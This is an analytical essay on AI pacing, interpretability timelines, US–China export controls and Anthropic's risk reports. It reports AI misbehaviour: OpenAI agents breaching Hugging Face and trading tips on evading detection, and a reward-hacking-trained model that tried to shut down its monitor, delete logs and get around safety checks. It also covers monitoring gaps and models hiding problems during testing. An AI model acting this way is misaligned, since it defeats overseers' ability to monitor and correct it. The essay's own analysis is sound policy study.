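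The monitoring described in August consists mostly of reading. Claude models review what other Claude models write and do inside the company, a further stage filters out false alarms, and staff check about 50 transcripts a week by hand. The filtering reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the categories tested it also discarded most of the real problems. Mowshowitz was unconvinced that monitoring would catch a model going badly wrong. He pointed out that Anthropic had noticed Claude's unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Here e exceeds a for a safeguard that already exists.

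Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and cited the cybersecurity incidents as a reason. It also decided in retrospect that the February risk had been "low". Mowshowitz would have leaned towards "medium". Anthropic's arguments were weaker than he had expected, which made him slightly less confident that the risk was low.

METR reached a similar view. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, its reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that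 Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments without altering their conclusions. Their unflattering judgement is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it and didn't.

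A year earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, and it also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities. That argument was reasonable both times, but frontier scaling weakens it because each new model is meant to be more capable than the last. AISI's tests suggest that models' ability to reason without writing out their reasoning is growing quickly, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its August argument that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

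These documents weaken one version of the moral hazard objection. Anthropic judges its models safe to release mainly because they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, and its interpretability tools play a modest part in that judgment. Too much trust in current interpretability is therefore unlikely to be driving the pace of scaling.

Anthropic's reasoning includes a few safeguards that it expects to have later. One danger it considers is that a model could plant hidden weaknesses in code to help a later, misaligned model. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic responds partly that it believes "such mitigation should be possible" and that it would invest what was necessary if required. Mowshowitz asked the company to commit to specific conditions for when this would be required and to say what it would then do. Anthropic also lists protections it plans to complete by the time AI can greatly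 accelerate AI research, including alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability. Mowshowitz doubted that the whole list would be enough and thought the company was not close to completing it. Planning to have protections ready before they are needed is sensible, but it only works if the company waits for them when they are late.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how much such expectations affect the pace. To show an effect, a researcher would need records of decisions about training and computing power, along with the interpretability forecasts the decision-makers saw. It would help to know whether a company has ever postponed a training run because those forecasts got worse, or brought one forward because they improved. Researchers could also run an experiment like the ones on carbon removal. They could tell some AI company staff that a reliable scan is likely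 by 2027 and others that it is likely by 2035, then ask each group how fast the company should build. The answers would be hypothetical, but they would come from people much closer to the decision than the public.

Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that outsiders should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. The evaluators now embedded at OpenAI could ask how the company sets its pace. Unless someone does, it will remain unproven whether expecting interpretability progress encourages scaling or makes no difference, though both are plausible.

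## Gaining time by slowing rivals

A developer that wants to wait for better interpretability tools has to consider who might overtake it in the meantime. In 2025, Amodei worried most about competition from China. He proposed that governments use export controls on chips to create a "security buffer", extra time for interpretability to advance before anyone builds the most powerful AI.

### The security buffer

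Frontier models need many advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. If China cannot buy them, its developers have less computing power and progress more slowly. Amodei believed that well-enforced export controls could put democracies one or two years ahead. He thought their developers could use part of that lead to wait for interpretability to improve before building powerful AI, and still build it first.

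He thought a year or two could decide whether the full diagnostic scan essentially works by the time it is needed. His evidence was that researchers could now trace a network's thoughts and pick out millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He expected that without export controls, the United States and China would reach powerful AI at the same time, which he thought would make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

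Two footnotes qualify the sentence about spending the lead. Footnote 10 adds that the time would also go to other ways of reducing risk, so interpretability would get only some of it. In footnote 11, he doubts that even companies in democracies could slow down, so the plan depends on a step he thought unlikely.

For the plan to work, the controls have to hold China back for long enough to matter. The leading developers, including those that compete with each other inside the leading country, then have to slow down and use the time to understand their models. The controls gain no time by themselves, because powerful AI arrives when the first developer builds it. That developer is probably American, so slowing the one in second place doesn't change the date. A lead only limits how long the developer in front can wait without being overtaken.

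### What a delay is worth

The race model gives a rough value for each year of waiting. Suppose the leaders put off danger by t years while interpretability research continues at its usual speed. Understanding may arrive during the delay. If it doesn't, the race resumes with the same odds as before, a 79% chance that danger comes first. The chance that understanding comes first is then

P = 1 − 0.79 × e^(−0.0924t)

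where 0.0924 is the yearly rate that corresponds to a median wait of 7.5 years for the full scan.

| Delay | Chance that understanding comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| 3 months | 23% |
| 6 months | 25% |
| 1 year | 28% |
| 2 years | 34% |
| 5 years | 50% |
| 22 years | 90% |

A two-year delay changes the outcome in about 13 cases out of 100. The delay is well worth having if the alternative is a catastrophe, but danger still comes first in about two-thirds of cases.

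These figures could be too pessimistic. If meeting the detection goal is enough, a one-year delay raises the chance from 50% to 65%. Extra time helps more when the research is nearly finished. If interpretability and capabilities research instead both build on their own progress, the starting chance is only 7%, but two extra years raise it to 20%.

The effect of a delay also depends on how people use the time. If developers moved enough staff and chips to interpretability research to double its speed during a one-year delay, the chance would rise to 34%, the same as with an ordinary two-year delay. If the research went at half speed because researchers had no new models to study, the chance would rise to only 25%.

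### A large lead in chips

The United States is far ahead of China in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, owned by Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer. The cooling equipment on the buildings indicates how much heat the computers give off, and therefore how much power they can use. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips are inside.

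They estimated that Horinger's working capacity was equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On current plans, Horinger will remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. They thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

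Production figures support the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on two possible outcomes of the competition with China, Anthropic cites an analysis with the same ratio for 2026 and expects Huawei's share to halve in 2027.

But besides Huawei's chips, Chinese developers use American ones that the controls were supposed to keep from them, and some of these are smuggled. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached the country. By comparison, Cottier and Bye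 estimate that all of Horinger's AI buildings together can power 0.286 gigawatts of computers, less than a fifth as much.

The smuggling has become a political scandal in the United States. NPR reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and returned less than two weeks later. According to PBS News, he told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Newsweek reported that he said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that officials may have mishandled an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore, and that House Democrats want records from it.

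Renting was easier than smuggling, and it was legal. A Chinese company could, for example, use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, because US law covered the sale of a chip, not remote access to it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's use of foreign cloud computing this year at the equivalent of a million H100s and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies rent about twelve times as much computing power abroad as Huawei runs at Horinger.

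In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. His figure measures existing capacity, while the ratio of 25 compares what two companies produce, so the two need not agree. American chips in Chinese hands probably explain part of the difference. The controls have worked well enough that executives at leading Chinese labs complain of a shortage of computing power, but they haven't stopped those labs from training strong models.

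### The rules since November 2026

The US government has now acted against renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.

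The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where US officials see a risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Factories that make advanced chips for designers the US has not approved now have fewer ways to show that the controls do not apply.

These measures fill an obvious gap, but most of their effect is still to come. AIAIAI.FYI reports that companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion in cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, and thinks Chinese labs may respond by training their models at home and serving users from abroad. The rule could therefore slow Chinese training considerably, though smuggled chips become more valuable once companies can't rent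 chips.

### A small lead in models

The security buffer depends on the lead in models, which is much smaller than the lead in chips. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public closed model on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the ability used in the Hugging Face attack. Wang estimates that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, and Anthropic said in May that the lead was "at least several months".

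These figures differ partly because they measure different things. A benchmark index, for instance, covers many tasks at which Chinese models do well. All the figures are uncertain because both sides have unreleased models. But nineteen months after Amodei's essay, none comes close to the one or two years he hoped for. In July, Zimmermann (2026) wrote in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

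A simple calculation shows how a big advantage in chips can give a short lead in models. Suppose a model's ability depends on effective computing power, which is the raw amount multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If this grows g-fold each year at the frontier, a country with R times less computing power and equally good methods trails by

lead in years = ln R / ln g

The table uses two illustrative growth rates. The lower one assumes that raw computing power triples each year. The higher one assumes that better methods also triple, each year, what a given amount of computing power can do.

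| US advantage in computing power | Lead if g = 3 | Lead if g = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 21 months | 11 months |
| 11 times | 26 months | 13 months |

The advantage of 11 comes from a study Anthropic cites, which estimated what the United States would have if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic thinks such action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the table suggests this is possible. But raising the advantage from 7 to 11 adds only two to five months to the lead. The same advantage in chips also gives a shorter lead when progress is faster, which weakens the plan now that AI is speeding up AI research.

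The actual lead is shorter than any in the table, probably because developers who are behind can learn from those ahead. Anthropic's main explanation, apart from access to chips, is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. It says Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs from American models. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company again asked for tighter controls in July, arguing that distillation was helping its rivals close the gap. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so there is reason to be cautious about its account, although OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

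Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* that Washington and the American labs moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. If they succeed, the American lead in models should grow over the next year or two. Using all of a three-month lead to wait would raise the chance that understanding comes first from 21% to 23%, and using all of a nine-month lead would raise it to 26%. Nobody would use the whole lead this way, because China would then catch up just as AI became most powerful.

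### Whether the leaders would spend it

Those with a lead in AI have good reasons to keep it. In June, Amodei likened a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If that is even roughly right, a government will be very reluctant to give up a year of its lead so that researchers can work on interpretability.

In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". The lead would shrink if American labs used it to slow down, but in this scenario they keep releasing models with sudden jumps in ability. Democracies use the "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. That could make AI safer, but it is not the slowdown that Amodei described a year earlier.

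By September 2026, Amodei wanted a slowdown and an extra year or two to work on alignment. He said coordinated pacing would let developers slow down without sacrificing the United States' lead. That is possible only if China slows down too, either by agreement or because tighter controls slow it as much as the leaders slow themselves. The second case is close to the original plan, except that the controls have to create the extra time while the leaders are using it. In November, he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is some evidence that a leading company will make sacrifices, but Anthropic was giving up an advantage to other companies, not to a foreign government.

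An American lead over China doesn't help Anthropic if OpenAI or Google overtakes it during a pause. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic's behaviour shows it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which is worth less than one percentage point in the race model. The leading American developers can use a national lead of one or two years only if they all slow down together, which requires an agreement between them or a law.

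Even then, nothing in the plan would make the companies spend the time on understanding their models. A company that delays its next model could put its researchers to work on the one after. It could also make progress on safeguards against misuse without learning anything about its models' goals, and that would be a good use of the time by the standard in footnote 10.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about 33% of the time. A plan for a two-year delay would then raise the overall chance that understanding comes first from 21% to about 25%, rather than to 34%. The conditions are not independent, since a government determined enough to enforce the controls might also make its own companies slow down. But on present evidence, 80% looks high for several of them, especially the length of the lead.

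### No rule for when to stop

The 2025 essay gives no rule for when the leaders should start using their lead, how much of it to use, or what would let them continue. Amodei wanted interpretability to be "on a more solid footing" first, a condition nobody could test. Without a rule, there will always be a case for waiting until the lead is a little longer or the models are a little closer to being dangerous, and the lead will be most valuable by the time the danger is clear.

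A usable rule would need an agreed way to measure the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. The estimates for 2026 show how much the answer matters. If officials know only that their lead is between three and nine months, cautious ones will plan for three and want to keep most of that, so the uncertainty reduces how much of the lead they will use.

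Developers could still agree in advance, for example, to stop building stronger models for six months once outside testers find that a model can do most of a top researcher's work, unless the testers also find that China is less than six months behind. Such a rule would be crude, and somebody would have to enforce it. But it would show that developers want their lead in order to gain time, which is hard to believe if they only ever try to extend it.

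### Asking others to slow first

Under the plan, China would have to accept a slowdown that American companies have not yet accepted. A Chinese official could equally propose that the United States fall two years behind so that China can use its lead to work on interpretability, but no American government would agree, even if the offer were sincere.

Amodei would answer that the two countries are not alike, because an autocracy with the most powerful AI could make its repression permanent. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, reporting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. In a US government test with a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to worry about who leads, but weaker reasons to think that American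 companies will be careful once they are ahead, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

The concern about autocracy also supports export controls, even if no one ever slows down. In 2025 Amodei described time for interpretability as an additional benefit of a policy he already favoured. He can reasonably support the controls for both reasons, but someone who doubts the argument about autocracy should not accept them for the sake of interpretability until there is some sign that the leaders will use the time for it.

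Controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a reply to the *2028* paper, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained that the company had chosen tougher measures over dialogue. In September, Amodei combined his call for pacing with a request to stop selling China chips and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry dismissed his essay as a Cold War script, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. A government that expects to be at another country's mercy in two years might do whatever it takes to catch up, including cutting back on safety.

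Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to be more willing to discuss safety when the United States is far ahead, but it offers no direct evidence for this. Official complaints aren't strong evidence against it either, because a government that dislikes the controls would complain whatever it planned to do. So far, cooperation and controls have coexisted. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but still wanted to keep the export controls. The new rule on remote access came two months after those steps, so it is not yet clear whether cooperation can survive much tighter controls.

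Another objection is that controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would end the American advantage for good. Huawei has benefited, and Parekh describes it as increasingly central to what remains of China's AI supply. Anthropic replies that China started its big chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips or memory. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030, but think the company is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia because the controls restrict what it most needs to grow. That is probably enough for a plan that needs only a few years of lead, but much less likely to be enough for a slowdown lasting decades.

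ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of unfounded confidence in its own opinions and unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. The accusation is too harsh on chipmaking, where the *2028* paper addresses the main counterargument and independent estimates largely support the paper. It is fairer on politics, such as the claim that China will cooperate more when it is losing.

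The best reply to all these objections is that near-parity would be worse. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models were only weeks behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. This argument is convincing, and critics of export controls need to answer it, but it shows only that a lead makes a slowdown easier. In 2026 the United States had a lead of several months, and its developers still sped up during the first half of the year.

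### Why a year or two may not be enough

The AI Futures Project accepts that leads matter but thinks the American lead is far too short. Eli Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long". The project doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help.

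The race model gives a similar scale. A delay of about five years gives understanding an even chance of arriving first, and a 90% chance requires about 22 years. Nobody expects export controls to produce a lead of even five years. Under the more hopeful assumption that meeting the detection goal is enough, a 90% chance requires a delay of four to five years, which is still more than twice the lead Amodei had in mind.

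Lifland's group would therefore reverse the order of the 2025 plan. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China.

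Their plan avoids asking rivals to go first, and an agreement could last much longer than any lead. An obvious risk is that an American pause uses up some of a short lead before China has agreed to anything. With a lead of three to nine months, the pause could not last long unless China responded quickly. A longer lead would make pausing first safer, so even people who prefer negotiation have some reason to want the controls. The disagreement is mainly about whether tightening them now would make China more or less willing to negotiate.

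## Gaining time by slowing the leading developers

Any long delay depends on the leading developers agreeing to slow down. In 2025, Amodei thought this was close to impossible. But on 12 September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Under this approach, which he calls pacing, developers would still train new models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

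### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Other companies, including Anthropic, had experienced similar but less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to them.

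Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic the week the essay came out and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing, but the plan is so detailed that Amodei had probably been working on it for longer than a few days.

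The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to the company, much like that of employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with those that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

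A company can take only the first step on its own, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The second step could break competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products. According to Ball, Amodei acknowledged that the second step needs a narrow antitrust waiver from the US government.

### How developers would use the time

Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause didn't meet this standard, but he thinks an extra year or two would now be valuable for four kinds of work.

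He calls the first operational excellence, which Ball describes as covering monitoring, secure test environments, and fixing flaws in training tasks and data. The second is alignment, or training models to behave well. The third is interpretability, which Amodei compares to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain. The last is testing, where developers need a wider range of evaluations because more capable models are better at seeming aligned while hiding problems.

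Interpretability is therefore one of four uses for the time, whereas in 2025 it was the main reason Amodei gave for wanting more time. The change makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI could probably have caught by switching on monitors it already had. A company can fix that kind of failure in months without a scientific breakthrough. But interpretability matters more than its place on the list suggests, because more behavioural tests will not be enough if models learn to hide problems during testing.

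Ball complains that all four kinds of work produce knowledge that never reaches the people who use the models. Her example is a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 tasks that were easy to cheat on. When it then failed to solve a hard proof honestly in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, it tried to shut down the program monitoring it and delete the log. It tried to get around the tool's safety checks in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% before this training. Anthropic published these results, but Ball found no warning about such behaviour in the security guide for Claude Code's users. She accepts that the experiment does not show Anthropic's released models behaving this way. Her point about the guide is fair, but the published results did reach other researchers, who are most able to use them.

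### Reactions and the White House accord

Altman replied for OpenAI on the day the essay appeared. In *Pacing the frontier*, Reece (2026) quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Karpf reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also responded favourably. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave more cautious support and that the White House pushed back.

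The White House nevertheless moved quickly. On 29 September, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is less dramatic than it sounds, because an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amodei described the accord as advocating measures similar to his first step. Auditors could help reveal whether a company keeps its promises, but hiring them does not by itself slow the company down.

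### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, badges and laptops, the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and a contract that lets them publish without its editorial control. Ball gives an example of why this could matter. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, where they made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips on evading restrictions and detection. OpenAI kept quiet about it, and the public found out only because independent researchers discovered it. An evaluator working inside the company, with a right to publish, might have reported it much sooner.

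Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a stake in the company. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts the firm approved before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

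Karpf also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and not independent enough to be a real check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's record this autumn is better than this suggests, because it published two assessments that an evaluator wanting only to please Anthropic would have withheld. In October it called Anthropic's argument about misalignment far from adequate, and in November it reported that the company's progress had sped up sharply.

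The criticism about authority is stronger, because Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's November report and nothing in METR's findings obliged the company to change course. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but it is too early to know how they will use their right to publish. OpenAI has named four outside groups, but their access falls short of what Altman promised.

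Karpf objects more broadly to companies setting the rules for their own industry. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter introducing his article, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Karpf would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

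### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, partly meets Karpf's objection because it proposes five principles for laws. First, developers would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Second, government agencies or licensed outside groups would test the models. Third, embedded evaluators would be compulsory. The fourth principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing.

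The government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him as saying that a company should remain liable for harm its carelessness causes, even if it complied with every AI law. That is close to what Karpf wanted, although Karpf would still object to a company's chief executive drafting the principles.

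The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The rule is meant to draw a line between two ways of using AI in development. Amodei points out that developers have used AI for years to make chips run more efficiently and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding what was happening. He thinks this may become possible soon and that any company would be reckless to do it.

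A waiting period slows the cycle because researchers have to keep working with the older, weaker model. It also gives people some time to find faults in the new model before it helps shape its successor. But someone must decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which research counts as improving capabilities, and the same engineering often serves both safety and capabilities.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capability research. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much such measures would delay two milestones, an AI system that fully automates AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work. They assumed that developers would keep to the measures for every improvement until AI became extremely capable.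 A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. A 60 to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. The first is delayed less because it comes sooner, which leaves less time for the waits to add up. These figures are medians, and the uncertainty is large.

The table puts the delays to the second milestone into the race model, with the same median waits as before.

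| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance that understanding comes first |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | None | 21% |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | 22% |
| 60 to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 23 to 24% |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 28 to 34% |

Before rounding, the 14-day wait adds about half a percentage point. Even the proposed law would gain less than half of the first extra year that Amodei wanted. Lifland's group also modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run, the long first stage of training, while other research continued. This would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

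Lifland still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible", partly because it lets a company practise a method it might later need to use for much longer. This is the best argument for the wait, because a company that has learned how to keep its newest model out of capability research for two weeks can more credibly promise to do so for three months.

### Stopping instead of slowing

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is much less impressed. After the first essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He said Amodei seemed to be proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, when the only safe choice was to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50.

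He supports this with a calculation that assumes six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that each wait delays all progress for the full 14 days. The total gain would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous. The second certainly is, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. This helps explain why the AI Futures Project's estimate is only about four weeks.

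Häggström also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so. His side of the debate calls its position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended SURA against the blogger Scott Alexander.

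In a reply that Stephen Downes quotes from the newsletter The Deep View, Anthropic says a pause by one company would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public discussion that is missing. Anthropic is probably right about the front-runner. If OpenAI or Google could build a similar model within weeks, a pause by Anthropic would delay the danger by only those weeks. The claim about public discussion is less convincing. If Anthropic, valued at well over a trillion dollars, stopped because it thought its product was too dangerous, governments would surely discuss it, though nobody knows what they would then do.

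Lifland's group wants a national pause, followed by talks with China. This plan would avoid handing the lead to another American company. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from AI, and believed that developers could build it safely. If Anthropic lost that last belief, he wrote, "we would stop".

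The promise to stop is consistent with his view that a general pause is infeasible, because one company can stop even if the whole industry cannot. But by Anthropic's own reasoning, its stopping would do little to protect anyone while others continued. It could still be right for the company to refuse to take part in something it thought wrong.

Mowshowitz disputes the belief on which the promise depends, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He says Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a year spent on operational excellence would prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face but would not make far more powerful systems safe.

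### The case against slowing down

Other critics think Amodei wants too much caution. David Sacks, the investor Trump chose as his AI adviser in 2024, attacked the idea of an AI regulator the month before the first essay. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same rules, moved ahead.

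Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. The US lead in models is three to nine months, which is enough for a 14-day wait and probably for a 90-day one, if the waits do not accumulate too much. It is not enough for a two-year wait unless China slows down too. Sacks's worry about queues is also reasonable, since an agency without enough expert staff could delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones. Amodei's rules would at least apply only to the most capable models.

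Slowing down also harms patients by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, a one-year delay could lead to many deaths. He accepts this harm because he thinks progress will still be fast and the dangers are serious. The amount of harm also depends on what developers slow. A company that stops using its newest model to build a better one can still let biologists use it to look for drugs, so a waiting period would harm patients less than a general pause.

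Goertzel, a veteran artificial general intelligence researcher, finds much of the concern reasonable but rejects the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. He thinks sincere worry is "thoroughly tangled up" with self-interest and elitism, and that people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives. That may be true of Amodei, but it could be just as true of people who profit from going faster. This is a reason to judge the plan by what it would do rather than by who benefits.

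### Whether pacing completes the 2025 argument

If AI advanced faster than interpretability, Amodei's 2025 plan depended on developers waiting, which he doubted they could do. Pacing is a better answer because it means slowing the leading developers whether or not interpretability succeeds on schedule.

In November, Amodei favoured blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Under a strict version of that rule, developers could continue only once they had adequate safeguards. Interpretability could help them show that their safeguards were adequate, but the prospect of better interpretability, which was the 2025 justification, would no longer be a reason to go on building.

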